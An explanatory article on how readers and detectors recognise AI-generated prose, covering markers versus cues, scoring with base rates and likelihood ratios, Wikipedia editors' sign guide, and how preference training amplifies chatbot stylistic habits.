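# How people recognise AI-generated prose, and how its markers change

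## What it means to recognise chatbot prose, and how recognition is scored

Chatbot prose is text written by a large language model trained to act as an assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, such text has appeared in email, student essays and much of the web. Many readers believe they can recognise it by its vocabulary, punctuation or sentence structure, and some can. Their accuracy depends on which model wrote the text and on what counts as a correct judgement, which people who argue about AI writing often define differently.

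### How a language model writes

A language model produces text one word at a time, as Fraser, Dawkins and Kiritchenko (2024) describe in their survey *Detecting AI-Generated Text*. At each step, the model computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary, given the words so far. The software draws one word, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Always taking the most likely word produces repetitive text, while drawing freely from the whole vocabulary lets in too many bad choices, so developers usually limit the draw to the more probable words.

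The model learns these probabilities from large collections of text. Researchers call the model at this stage a base model, and it only continues text. Given the opening of a story, it produces more of the story. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training, in which they train it further on example answers and on people's ratings of its own answers, until a request for a lighthearted fantasy story produces one. The model still generates one word at a time, but post-training has changed which words are probable.

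Post-training also seems to move models' prose away from human writing. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) summarises an experiment by Reinhart and colleagues in which models continued 500-word passages by human writers. The post-trained models used present participial clauses (such as "slamming the door behind her" in "she left, slamming the door behind her") two to five times as often as people did. The base versions of Llama, Meta's model, came closer to human text. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) also reports that a Llama base model matched human English best, and that davinci-002, an old OpenAI base model, did very well. But post-training may not fully explain the difference, because davinci-002 was also the last model in that comparison trained without text from earlier language models.

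### Markers and cues

A *marker* is a feature measurably more common in chatbot prose than in comparable human prose at a given date. Counting can establish a marker even if no reader has noticed it. A *cue* is a feature that a reader relies on when judging who wrote a text, and it may or may not be a marker.

Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, compared the features that make readers suspect AI with those that indicate it, using the same texts. They showed people short self-descriptions of the kind found on Airbnb, dating sites and freelancers' profiles, half of them generated by GPT-2 or GPT-3, which are older than ChatGPT. They then fitted one statistical model to predict which profiles people *called* AI-generated, and another to predict which ones *were*. Repetitive content predicted both, so readers were right to use it. Grammatical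 mistakes raised the odds that readers would suspect AI by about 5%, but lowered the odds that the profile was AI-generated by about 15%. First-person speech made readers think of a human author, but had no clear relation to whether the author was human. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026) reports that students explaining why a text seemed AI-generated pointed to errors in conflicting ways.

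Participial clauses seem to be a marker of AI-generated prose that few readers use as a cue. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that the models it tested used more of them than people did in every kind of writing, except for the Qwen models in creative writing. When Jakesch and colleagues asked participants to explain a judgement, the participants mostly mentioned family and life experience, pronouns, correct grammar, and warmth of tone.

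The em dash is the reverse case, a popular cue that no longer marks the prose of most of the newest models. Drucker (2026), in *Why is AI obsessed with the em dash?*, recounts how social media users accused Nike of using AI in May 2026 because a post about the tennis player Jannik Sinner contained a dash. Older versions of ChatGPT did overuse it. But when Druck (2026), in *AI Tells*, compared 10,000 human articles with articles on the same topics from nine models, GPT-6 Astra's em-dash rate was 88% below the human rate from before ChatGPT, and Claude Opus 5's was about level with human writers. A similar comparison by *The Economist* in July, reprinted in Hindustan Times as *How to spot AI writing*, found Claude still above the human rate and ChatGPT well below it. The two comparisons differ slightly on Claude, but neither gives any reason to suspect the current ChatGPT because of a dash.

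Pew Research Center, however, found that dashes became more common on the web, rising from 4.58 per 10,000 words of text around July 2024 to 11.19 around January 2026. This is compatible with Druck's result, because the count ends before GPT-6 Astra came out and mixes human writing with the output of models of all ages. Claims about a marker should therefore specify the date and model they apply to.

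A marker of AI prose also needs a stated comparison. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, found a more varied vocabulary in AI text than in human text from Wikipedia, WikiHow, Reddit and scientific abstracts. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) reports a less varied vocabulary in text from recent post-trained models than in professional news writing. These findings may both be correct, because the studies used different models and compared them with very different human writing. A varied vocabulary in one setting therefore can't be assumed to be a sign of AI in the other.

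### Generated, edited, or just bad

Someone who asks "Was this AI?" may want to know whether a model wrote the whole text, or whether a model edited a person's draft. Quite often, they mean that the text is bad.

Fraser and colleagues describe a range from fully human to fully automatic writing. At one end, a user types "please write a story" and the model supplies everything. Further along, the user supplies a message, or a complete text for the model to paraphrase, translate or polish. Some documents alternate human and AI passages.

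Shan and colleagues tested whether AI editing leaves the same traces as AI generation, only weaker. They had eight models write texts from scratch, had three of those models edit 1,000 human documents under 31 different instructions, and measured 14 features of style. The generated texts stood out for their varied vocabulary and for their entropy, which here means how evenly a text uses its different words. Editing raised the variety only slightly and lowered the entropy. By these measures, edited text stayed close to its human original. A classifier using the 14 features correctly ranked a random pair of one edited and one generated text 98% of the time, but a pair of one edited and one human text only 80% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.

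Editing does leave traces, but mostly outside the 14 features. In the same tests, a neural detector built to find editing from the raw text ranked edited against human text correctly 97% of the time. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that even minimal AI edits to essays increased adjectives by 40 to 87% and cut pronouns by 31 to 56%. By contrast, the clearest effect of editing in Shan and colleagues' study was a *smaller* share of content words such as nouns and adjectives. Different source texts may explain the mismatch. Being good at spotting generated essays doesn't show that a reader can spot edited ones.

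Even "edited with AI" can describe very different amounts and kinds of editing. *MixDetect* (2026) separates the scope of editing (how much of the text the model touched) from its intensity (how heavily), and multiplies them to get an overall amount. Completely rewriting one paragraph can therefore produce the same total as lightly editing every sentence, though most people would feel quite differently about the two.

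Judging the quality of prose is also different from recognising who wrote it, and relying on quality can mislead readers. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), readers tried to tell a machine translation from a human one. Voice and emotional tone came up in 2 of 17 correct guesses and in 5 of 13 wrong ones. Readers who guessed wrong had found the human translation "flat" and "mechanical" and so took it for the machine's. The numbers are tiny, but the mistake is easy to make because people write dull prose too.

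### Scoring a reader

Suppose a reader gets 60 texts in random order, 30 by people and 30 by a chatbot, and labels each one as human or AI. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) set up their tests like this in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, pairing each human article with an AI-generated one with the same title. The *true positive rate* is the share of AI texts that the reader labels as AI, and the *false positive rate* is the share of human texts that the reader labels as AI. If the reader labels 24 of the AI texts and 3 of the human texts as AI, the rates are 80% and 10%.

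A reader performs at chance when they are as likely to flag a human text as an AI one. Someone flipping a coin flags about 50% of each. Someone who calls everything AI flags 100% of each, and so catches every chatbot text without being able to tell the difference. In Russell and colleagues' test, readers who seldom or never used chatbots for writing flagged an average of 56.7% of the AI texts and about 52% of the human ones, which is close to coin-flipping. With only 60 texts, a person who guesses throughout will usually get between 23 and 37 right, so one reader's score of 36 is weak evidence of skill.

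Accuracy, the share of all labels that are right, hides most of this. Four imaginary readers:

| Reader | True positive rate | False positive rate | Accuracy, half the texts AI | Accuracy, one text in ten AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious: misses 6 AI texts, flags no human | 80% | 0% | 90% | 98% |
| Suspicious: catches every AI text, flags 6 humans | 100% | 20% | 90% | 82% |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
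| Never suspects anything | 0% | 0% | 50% | 90% |

The cautious reader and the suspicious reader are both 90% accurate on the 60 texts, but only the suspicious reader accuses innocent students. That difference would matter a great deal to a teacher choosing between them. In the last column, the reader with 90% accuracy catches none of the AI texts.

The last two columns differ in their *base rate*, the share of AI-written texts among all the texts in question. Experimenters choose this rate, usually setting it at one half. Outside experiments, it depends on which texts are counted. Pew Research Center ran a detector over a random sample of 10,000 English-language webpages from July 2026 and found significant signs of AI writing or substantial AI editing on 10% of them. Druck, who works at the search-marketing company Graphite, cites the company's estimate that half of new online articles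 are AI-generated. Both figures can be roughly right, because Graphite's covers only new articles and Pew's covers webpages in general.

The same caution applies to software. Pangram, a detection company, claims 99.98% accuracy, according to *The Economist*'s article, but a user cannot work out from that figure alone how many human writers the program would flag. Detectors usually give a score, and the user decides how high it must be before a text counts as AI. Raising that threshold means fewer human texts are wrongly flagged but more AI texts are missed. Researchers therefore often fix the false positive rate at a low level, such as 1%, and report the true positive rate at that threshold. Human readers have no adjustable threshold, so Russell and colleagues report both rates.

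A false positive rate of zero also deserves some suspicion when it is based on 30 human texts. A reader who wrongly flags an average of one human text in ten would still make no mistakes on 30 of them about 4% of the time.

### What a marker is worth

Two rates of the same kind put a number on a single marker:

likelihood ratio = rate of the feature in AI text ÷ rate of the feature in human text

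Suppose, as an invented example, that the phrase "a testament to" appears in 12 of every 100 AI texts and 3 of every 100 human ones. The likelihood ratio is 12 ÷ 3 = 4. In a collection with equal numbers of both, 15 of every 200 texts contain the phrase and 12 of those are AI-written, so a text with the phrase has an 80% chance of being AI-written. If the collection has a smaller share of AI texts, that chance drops, although the ratio stays at 4. A ratio of 1 would make the phrase useless as evidence, and a ratio below 1 would be evidence of a human author. The absence of the phrase has a ratio of 88 ÷ 97, or about 0.91, which is hardly evidence because most AI texts don't contain the phrase either.

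Published ratios often compare how frequently a phrasing occurs, not the share of texts that contain it. Druck, for example, reports that GPT-6 Astra uses corrective phrasing such as "rather than" 12 times as often as human writers. A few texts that use the phrasing heavily can raise that ratio, so the chance that a given text contains it at least once may differ much less between the model and human writers.

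The bottom half of the fraction, how often the marker appears in human writing, is easy to forget. Wikipedia's volunteers, whose guide FlowingData's *signs of ai writing on wikipedia* (2025) quotes, warn that text with the listed signs is not always AI-generated, because models learn from human writing. In *The Em Dash Is Only an AI Fingerprint*, Miranda (2026) says he picked up the dash from William Zinsser's *On Writing Well* long before ChatGPT, and he objects when people tell him that his dashes sound like AI. If a writer puts a dash in nine texts out of ten, the ratio for finding one cannot rise above 10 ÷ 9, even if every AI text contains one.

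A reader who finds several markers in one text can multiply their ratios only if, within AI texts and within human texts, the presence of one marker doesn't change the chance of finding the others. Suppose a second invented phrase, "plays a crucial role", has the same rates as the first, appearing in 12 of 100 AI texts and 3 of 100 human texts. If the two phrases occurred independently within each group, both would appear in 1.44% of AI texts and 0.09% of human texts, and the combined ratio would be 4 × 4 = 16.

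But both phrases belong to the same formal style, and people who use one probably use the other. Suppose they appear together in 6 of 100 AI texts and 2 of 100 human texts. The ratio for the pair is then 3, lower than for either phrase alone. Among texts that contain the first phrase, the second appears in half of the AI texts (6 of 12) and two-thirds of the human ones (2 of 3), so finding it as well should make the reader slightly less suspicious. A reader who multiplies the ratios for five such phrases is mostly counting the same formality five times.

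The usual remedy is to weigh the features together. Shan and colleagues used logistic regression, a formula that gives each of the 14 features a weight and adds them up. They chose the weights jointly so that overlapping features would not be counted twice in full. The formula correctly labelled 92% of texts in sets with equal numbers of human and AI texts. When they trained and tested it on one model's output at a time, accuracy ranged from 99% for Qwen 7B to 79% for GPT-OSS 120B.

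## How readers drew up lists of signs, and what is on them

### Leftover phrases and "delve"

The first signs that readers shared were copying mistakes. Early chatbots often mentioned that they were chatbots or refused a request with a stock apology, and people who pasted the output without reading it published those sentences too. In 2023 Gizmodo, following up a CNBC report, described Amazon reviews of waist trainers, car batteries and children's textbooks, most of which began with "As an AI language model". One review included a statement that the writer had no body, followed by praise for comfortable clothing during pregnancy. Similar sentences exposed spam accounts on Twitter, according to Vice's *AI Spam Is Already Flooding the Internet*. A user posting as Conspirador Norteño traced them to a network of at least 59,645 accounts.

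Phrases like these come close to proof, but some text that contains them isn't AI writing passed off as human. When Vice searched Twitter for "I cannot generate inappropriate content", the results included people who had posted the sentence as a joke and bots that openly ran on a language model.

Researchers have also left chatbot phrases in their papers. Scientific American reported in *AI Chatbots Have Thoroughly Infiltrated Scientific Publishing* that a paper in the Elsevier journal *Surfaces and Interfaces* contained the words "certainly, here is a possible introduction for your topic". Glynn (2024), in *Suspected Undeclared Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Academic Literature*, describes Academ-AI, a collection of research papers that seem to contain undeclared AI text, most of them identifiable by similar phrases.

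Leftovers only expose careless people, so to find the others, readers began to look for ordinary words that chatbots overuse. In spring 2024 they settled on "delve". Jeremy Nguyen, a user of the social network X, counted the word in medical and scientific publications and found it four times as often in 2023 as in 2022, according to The Decoder's *Statistics on an empty phrase show possible impact of ChatGPT on science*. His count also showed a rise before 2023, ChatGPT's first full year.

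That July the linguist Mark Liberman looked more closely at the evidence in Language Log's *Are LLMs writing PubMed articles?*, a response to Kobak and colleagues' study of 14 million abstracts in PubMed, a database of medical research. Kobak and colleagues had extended each word's trend from before 2023 and compared it with the word's later use. "Delves" appeared in 25 times as many 2024 abstracts as the trend predicted. From the surplus of such words, they concluded that authors had used language models on at least 10% of that year's abstracts.

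Liberman was sceptical. He pointed out that even if a chatbot had written every 2024 record containing a form of "delve", those would make up only 0.59% of the records. His figures for five words make the problem clearer. The last column is calculated from them, and the 2024 counts cover only part of the year.

| Word, all forms | Per 100,000 records, 2022 | Per 100,000 records, 2024 | Ratio | Share of the 2024 rate above the 2022 level |
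|---|---|---|---|---|
| delve | 35 | 591 | 16.7 | 94% |
| showcase | 107 | 479 | 4.5 | 78% |
| surpass | 112 | 466 | 4.2 | 76% |
| emphasize | 1,009 | 2,372 | 2.4 | 57% |
| potential | 25,591 | 28,909 | 1.1 | 11% |

Assuming that authors would have kept using "delve" at its 2022 rate without chatbots, about 94% of the 2024 records with the word contain it because of something new, most plausibly a chatbot. This is why "delve" became such a popular sign of AI use. But more than 99% of records don't contain it, so it can't reveal much of that use.

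Unlike "delve", "potential" is nearly useless for judging a single abstract, because people were already using it everywhere, yet its extra uses amount to about 3.3% of all records. An estimate that draws on common words can therefore reach a much higher total than one based on "delve" alone, so Liberman's 0.59% doesn't refute the 10% estimate. He claimed only that the estimate depends on a statistical model he hadn't evaluated.

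His other objection was that words go in and out of fashion anyway. In PubMed, "delve" had been gaining on "explore" since 2009, and in a large collection of American English it had been rising since the 1940s. Liberman accepted that these trends don't explain a sixteenfold jump in two years. But they make the 2022 rate a slightly unreliable estimate of what people would have written without chatbots.

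### Wikipedia's field guide

Wikipedia's volunteer editors needed more than one word to judge by, because they had to decide what to do with each suspicious edit. Some of them formed WikiProject AI Cleanup after noticing a lot of unnatural writing that looked AI-generated, one member told 404 Media in *The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes*. The group has tracked such text since late 2023.

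Wikipedia's list of signs started small. Around May 2025, WikiProject AI Cleanup's *AI catchphrases* was an unfinished essay, mostly about ChatGPT, with only sample phrases under two of its headings. It covered formulaic claims of importance, travel-brochure language, summaries, lists and emoji. It had no entry for the em dash, "not X but Y" contrasts or groups of three, which many people would now name first. By October 2025, in a passage that FlowingData quoted, the editors were describing a catalogue of patterns they had seen in "many thousands of instances" of AI-generated text.

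The current guide is *Signs of AI writing*, by Wikipedia's WikiProject AI Cleanup. A typical entry lists words to watch for, explains the pattern, and quotes real passages with a link to the edit that introduced them. Many entries also note innocent explanations for the pattern. The editors sort the signs into content, grammar, style, messages that a chatbot meant for its user, and faulty page code. They keep separate lists of signs that have gone out of date and signs that never worked.

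The editors seldom know for certain who wrote a submission, unless it contains a leftover chatbot message. Most of the examples in their collection must therefore be texts that already looked AI-written to somebody. The collection is likely to miss chatbot prose without the familiar signs, and it may include pompous prose written by people.

The list is advice, and the wider Wikipedia community has not reviewed it. It describes patterns on Wikipedia, some of which may not hold elsewhere, and doesn't prohibit any of them ("No one is taking your em-dashes away", in the version quoted by FlowingData). Its editors ask people not to stop at removing the signs, because someone who deletes the bold type from an AI-written article may leave an invented source in place and will have made the problem harder to notice.

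This caution matters because editors have been able to nominate suspected AI articles for speedy deletion, a shortened procedure, since August 2025. Only the most objective signs count. A high score from AI-detection software doesn't, and neither does heavy use of words like "tapestry" and "pivotal".

An earlier 2026 copy of the guide also listed cues that editors often use and shouldn't:

- Perfect grammar, because plenty of editors write well.
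- Formal or academic prose in general, because chatbots overuse *particular* words and not everything that sounds learned.
- "Robotic" prose, because chatbots by default lean towards the positive and the wordy, which may not sound robotic to someone unfamiliar with them.
- Missing sources, because more than 570,000 Wikipedia articles carry a request for citations, most of them older than chatbots, and chatbots that search the web now supply citations freely (though not always accurate ones).

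The editors suggest checking the date for evidence that a person wrote something, since they regard any edit from before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 as safely human. They also suggest asking the writer, because someone who can explain how a wrong link got into an article, and supply the right one, probably made an ordinary mistake.

The same copy included a mistaken claim that heavy chatbot users, who judge articles correctly about 90% of the time, have probably made one false accusation if they tag ten pages as AI-written. This ignores the base rate, the share of all pages that are AI-written. Suppose one page in ten is AI-written and the user is right about 90% of both kinds. Out of 100 pages, they will tag 9 of the 10 AI pages and 9 of the 90 human ones, so half of the accusations will be false. The October 2026 copy no longer includes the claim.

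The Decoder's *Here's how to spot AI writing, according to Wikipedia editors* reported that the editors' main advice is to look for several signs together, because the words chatbots overuse tend to appear in groups. The editors say one or two of these words may be a coincidence, but an edit that adds many of them is among the strongest signs of AI.

This is consistent with the warning against multiplying the likelihood ratios of phrases that belong to the same style, as long as the reader treats the whole cluster as one piece of evidence and asks how often people produce such a cluster. A human writer may well use "crucial" and "enhance" in one paragraph, but hardly ever uses eight such words. Signs of different kinds add more evidence than signs of the same kind, because one style is less likely to explain them all. ChatGPT, for example, may attach a tracking tag containing its name to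 the web links it supplies. The tag shows that someone used ChatGPT, possibly just to find a source, and a cluster of words ChatGPT often uses in the same edit makes it more likely that ChatGPT also wrote the text.

The signs that Wikipedia editors now see most often are less famous than "delve" or the em dash. As of October 2026, WikiProject AI Cleanup says the most common signs in new AI text, apart from unambiguous leftovers, are Markdown formatting, AI-written edit summaries, disclaimers about the availability of sources, vague statements of connection, and a formulaic emphasis on media coverage.

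### Words

An invented example of AI-generated prose is "The harbour boasts a vibrant fish market, which serves as a testament to the town's enduring spirit." A person might have written that the harbour has a busy fish market.

Researchers have counted words more than any other kind of sign. Besides "delve", "showcase" and "underscore", the guide's list includes "crucial", "intricate", "pivotal" and "tapestry", and the preferred words change from one model to the next. Most of the studies used scientific abstracts or fiction, as WikiProject AI Cleanup acknowledges, so the claim that the same words are common in AI-written encyclopedia articles rests more on the editors' experience. Context matters too, since "underscore" can also mean a line under a word.

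Chatbots tend to avoid "is" and "has", often writing "serves as", "features" or "boasts" instead. The editors cite Geng and Trotta, who found that "is" and "are" became more than 10% less common in academic writing in 2023, after years of little change. Geng and Trotta also had GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, revise sentences from 10,000 abstracts, and the revised versions contained fewer uses of "is" and "are". This second result is especially useful because a known model made the changes, while a drop across a whole literature could have several causes. It applies to GPT-3.5, though. The editors also make an exception for the first sentence of a Wikipedia article, which chatbots write in the usual "X is a..." form because their training data contains so many examples.

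Another habit at this level is calling the same thing by a new name each time. In an invented match report, a goalkeeper might become "the shot-stopper", then "the veteran" and then "the Leeds native" within three sentences. Some schoolteachers encourage this, and newspaper editors make fun of it. The habit could give a text an unusually varied vocabulary. Shan and colleagues measured variety in the output of eight models and found that, on average, the generated texts scored two standard deviations above the human ones. If human scores follow a bell curve, only about one human text in forty would score as high as the average AI text.

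### Importance formulas and hedges

Chatbots also tend to explain why a fact matters when nobody would have wondered. An invented example is "The footbridge opened in 1974, marking a pivotal moment in the village's development and reflecting a broader shift toward pedestrian infrastructure."

WikiProject AI Cleanup has found such formulas in passages about very minor subjects. One, about the spelling of a Philippine town's name, claimed that the etymology showed "the transformative power of unity". Another, about a fish from Lake Malawi, said that nobody had assessed the species' conservation status, then discussed the health of the lake and the dangers of overfishing. Sometimes the text says that its subject is minor, then calls it important anyway.

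The formula is often a participial clause at the end of a sentence, such as "reflecting a broader shift". For this entry the editors cite a corpus comparison, Reinhart and colleagues' *Do LLMs write like humans?* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, February 2025), which found that post-trained models used such clauses at two to five times the human rate. The finding covers models available by then, so it can't be assumed for GPT-5 or anything later. The count also includes harmless clauses, so it confirms the grammatical habit but not that chatbots use it to inflate importance.

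A newer version of the formula, more common since 2025, points to a subject's press coverage. In August 2025 someone added a sentence to the Wikipedia article on a pancake restaurant in Adelaide, saying that ABC News coverage of nearby incidents underlined the restaurant's role as a well-known late-night venue. The cited source didn't exist. WikiProject AI Cleanup also lists the remark that a person or company maintains "an active social media presence". The editors say this was fairly uncommon on Wikipedia before about 2024, which at least compares it with earlier human text, but they give no rate.

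Hedges have changed as well. Older ones lectured the reader, as in "It is important to note that local rules may vary." The editors date this kind to the period from 2022 to 2024 and now list it under historical signs. Newer hedges concern missing information, as in "While details of her early life are not widely documented, she likely developed an interest in music at school." (Both examples are invented.) A chatbot with web search may write this when it finds nothing, or when the user's documents don't cover the point. The editors regard the whole sentence as speculation, including the claim that no documentation exists. When the missing information is about someone's private life, the chatbot may even write that the person "maintains a low profile".

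### Punctuation

The em dash is the best-known sign, and the guide's claim about it is narrower than the popular one. WikiProject AI Cleanup compares chatbots with *nonprofessional* writers in the same genre, and looks at where the dashes go as well as how many there are. Many people would have used a comma instead of the dash in this invented example: "The council had a plan — and, for once, a budget." The editors say chatbots often use the dash this way to add punch, like advertising copy, and do so much more on discussion pages than in articles.

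Frequent dashes are already an unreliable sign of text from recent models, since Druck found far fewer dashes in GPT-6 Astra's articles than in human ones. OpenAI had been trying to curb dashes since GPT-5.1 in late 2025. A cluster of them may still help an editor searching old discussions for text from earlier models.

Shan and colleagues found that the percentage of punctuation marks, one of their 14 features, was moderately useful for telling AI text from human text. Its usefulness varied more with the kind of writing and the model than that of the two strongest features did.

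Whether quotation marks are curly or straight can depend on the software. ChatGPT and DeepSeek typically produce curly quotation marks and apostrophes, while Claude and Gemini usually produce straight ones. But Microsoft Word and Apple's phones and computers also curl them by default. Curly quotation marks may therefore come from a person typing on an iPhone, and text with straight ones may still come from Claude.

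### Corrective contrasts and groups of three

This invented sentence shows both: "The community garden is not just a place to grow vegetables; it is a space for connection, healing and hope." The first half corrects a belief that no reader had expressed. The second half lists three things, and it is hard to say what the third adds.

WikiProject AI Cleanup distinguishes two main forms of the contrast. The writer keeps the first description and adds to it in "not just X, but also Y", but rejects it in "not X, but Y". The contrast can also run over two sentences, as in an example about a man from a famous theatrical family whose own life, "however", took another path. The editors note that people write all of these too, particularly in articles about common misconceptions.

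For corrective contrasts there is at least one recent count, Druck's twelvefold rate for GPT-6 Astra.

The evidence for groups of three is weaker. For this entry, the editors cite Russell and colleagues' study of human readers and a *New York Times* essay by Sam Kriss. Those sources show that people notice the pattern in chatbot prose, which makes it a cue. They don't establish how much more often chatbots use it than comparable writers do. Speeches, advertisements and fairy tales are full of threes, so a single group of three is poor evidence that a chatbot wrote something, whatever the rate.

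### Lists, bold type and headings

The typical chatbot list has a short label in bold type at the start of each item, then a colon and an explanation:

- **Affordable Travel:** The new tram costs less than the bus.
- **Local Impact:** Shops near the stops report more customers.

This invented pair also capitalises the main words of each label, as chatbots tend to do in headings. The guide's other layout signs are emoji in front of headings, small tables that a sentence could replace, and a horizontal line before each new section.

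Much of this comes from Markdown, a simple code in which asterisks produce bold type and hash symbols produce headings. Developers often tell their models to use it, and chatbot apps turn it into formatted text. In its standing instructions for Claude Sonnet 3.5 from November 2024, which WikiProject AI Cleanup quotes, Anthropic asked for this formatting and even specified the single space after a hash symbol.

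Wikipedia has its own markup code, so when someone pastes Markdown into an article, the asterisks stay visible and hash symbols become a numbered list. The group's 2025 essay called this a strong indicator of AI. The later guide is more cautious, because programmers write Markdown every day, and so do many people on Reddit and Discord, who may assume that Wikipedia accepts it. The editors now give real weight to Markdown mixed with broken Wikipedia code, which suggests that a chatbot failed to reproduce Wikipedia's format.

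Markdown is the clearest case of a sign whose value depends on where it appears. It is one of the most common signs in new AI text on Wikipedia, where human editors have little reason to use it. On a site that uses Markdown for formatting, its asterisks would have a likelihood ratio much closer to 1. The asterisks also disappear if the user copies only the words, so their absence is weak evidence that a person wrote the text.

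### Vague optimistic endings

An invented example reads, "Despite its historic charm, Aldermere faces several challenges, including flooding and a shortage of housing. With continued investment and a strong sense of community, the town is well placed to thrive."

WikiProject AI Cleanup has found this ending on articles about the Panama Canal, an Afghan television channel and pyroelectric materials, which generate electricity when their temperature changes. The subject gets praise, then challenges, and finally a hopeful remark about the future. In an article on hydrocarbon economies, the contributor left in a sentence saying that the section "would speculate on potential developments". The editors stress that the sign is the fixed sequence. An article may discuss real problems, or use the word "challenging", without being AI-written.

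They support the entry with examples but don't compare how often the ending appears in human-written articles. The examples are fairly persuasive evidence of a habit, because it is odd for articles about a canal and a television channel to end the same way. But the examples don't show what fraction of human-written town profiles also end that way, and brochures often do.

Older chatbots also often ended a section by repeating its main point after "In summary" or "In conclusion". The 2025 essay said that this works well in school essays, where teachers ask for it. The editors now treat such endings as a historical sign, useful mainly for finding AI text that went unnoticed at the time.

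### How much the visible features capture

Every sign on these lists is something a reader can see in the text. Software can also measure differences that no reader would notice, so researchers can ask how much the lists leave out.

Vishnyakov and Gaintseva (2026), in *SV-Detect*, built a detector from the numbers a language model computes internally. As the model processes a text, each of its layers turns every word, or piece of a word, into a long list of numbers. Vishnyakov and Gaintseva ran human and AI texts through GPT-Neo, a small older model, and averaged these numbers over each text. In the simplest version of their method, they then subtracted the average for human texts from the average for AI texts, which gave each layer a direction pointing from "human" towards "AI". The detector scores a new text by measuring how closely the text's numbers line up with that direction at every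 layer and combining the results with a logistic regression.

They report performance as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the share of random pairs of one AI text and one human text that a detector ranks correctly. Guessing gives 50%.

On DetectRL, a collection of test texts, the detector reached an AUROC of 99.8% to 100% when its training and test texts came from the same source. This test is easy by current standards because DetectRL's AI texts come from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2, Llama 2 and an early Claude. On a second collection, MIRAGE, the detector reached about 98% for fully generated text after training on only 500 human texts and versions of them polished by GPT-3.5.

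Vishnyakov and Gaintseva examined what the detector had learned and found that its directions partly matched recognisable features of vocabulary and style. One AI passage that it caught includes the words "serves as a silent testament" and a dash, which any Wikipedia editor would also have noticed. But the directions also carried a good deal of information that the hand-picked surface features did not capture. Even a complete list of visible signs would therefore probably leave out some of the differences between AI and human text.

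Shan and colleagues, by contrast, used only features that a person can understand, such as sentence length and the share of long words. To test whether AI text has one profile or a different one for each model and genre, they trained their classifier 14 times: once on everything, once for each of five kinds of writing, and once for each of eight models. Each time, they scrambled the values of one feature, retrained the classifier and measured how much accuracy it lost. The larger the loss, the more the classifier had relied on that feature.

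Variety of vocabulary was among the five most important features in 13 of the 14 cases, and entropy (evenness of word use) was in 12. Both were higher in AI text. Most of the other features mattered for some models or genres and hardly at all for others, so signs learned from one chatbot or one kind of document may not apply to another.

The profile also remained recognisable when the software picked words more freely. With one Llama model, accuracy fell from 82.2% at the most cautious setting to 79.5% at the freest. But all eight models came from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and GPT-OSS families, which anyone can download, so the study doesn't show that the current ChatGPT or Claude has the same profile.

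The profile also did not apply to human text that a model had edited. For this part of the study, Shan and colleagues asked models for eight types of edit, from correcting grammar to adding detail, and told them to change 30%, 50% or 70% of the text. Models don't follow such targets exactly, so the researchers measured the actual change by counting the words an editor would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one version into the other, then dividing by the length of the longer version.

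Editing changed the share of content words more than any other feature, but that share had contributed little to recognising generated text. Editing also lowered entropy, which was higher in generated text than in human text, so a detector that relies on entropy could rate an edited draft as more human than the original.

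## How training gives chatbots a recognisable style

The most common explanation for chatbots' recognisable style is that raters slightly prefer some phrases, and post-training turns this slight preference into a strong habit. Some steps in this explanation have good evidence, but others are close to guesswork because the companies behind the best-known chatbots don't publish their training data.

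### From a slight preference to a strong habit

The process starts with *preference data*. A model writes two answers to the same request, and a rater, either a person or another language model, picks the better one. Nobody asks the raters about vocabulary or layout, but their choices contain information about both. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs from a widely used collection. People picked the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when the other had none, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none.

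The developer then trains a *reward model* on these choices. It gives each answer a score, and training adjusts the scores until the difference between two of them predicts which answer raters will pick:

chance that raters pick A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose two answers are equally good except that one contains a certain phrase, and raters pick the one with the phrase 52.4% of the time. A reward model that has learned this preference accurately adds about 0.096 to the score of the answer with the phrase, because 1 ÷ (1 + e^−0.096) is 0.524.

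Reward models can also exaggerate people's preferences. Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite answers to contain much more of one feature, such as jargon or vagueness, and compared the verdicts of four reward models with the majority verdict of three people. For jargon and vagueness, the verdicts differed more than half the time. Averaged over five features, having more of the feature correlated weakly with lower approval from people (−0.12) and more strongly with higher scores from a reward model (+0.36). People may like a little jargon, while the reward model learns to give higher scores the more jargon an answer contains. For lists, the verdicts differed only about 15% of the time, so chatbots may produce so many lists because people like them.

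Next comes optimisation. The chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training software makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, because the chatbot may otherwise end up producing nonsense that happens to score well. If the phrase earns the same bonus everywhere and training runs to its theoretical end point, it multiplies the odds of an answer containing the phrase by

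e^(bonus ÷ β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, the bonus of 0.096 multiplies the odds by 2.6, so a phrase that started in 1% of answers ends up in 2.6%. With β at 0.02, it multiplies them by about 120, and the phrase ends up in more than half of all answers. The raters' preference is the same 52.4% in both cases. Real training is messier than this, and some developers skip the separate reward model and train on the pairs directly, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). But a preference too weak for any rater to notice can, in principle, become a habit that every user notices.

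Developers also train new models on chatbots' answers. In supervised fine-tuning, which usually comes before optimisation, a model learns to imitate example answers, often written by another model. If 2.6% of the examples contain the phrase, the new model starts out using it at about that rate, and optimisation with the same bonus and β at 0.1 raises the rate above 6%.

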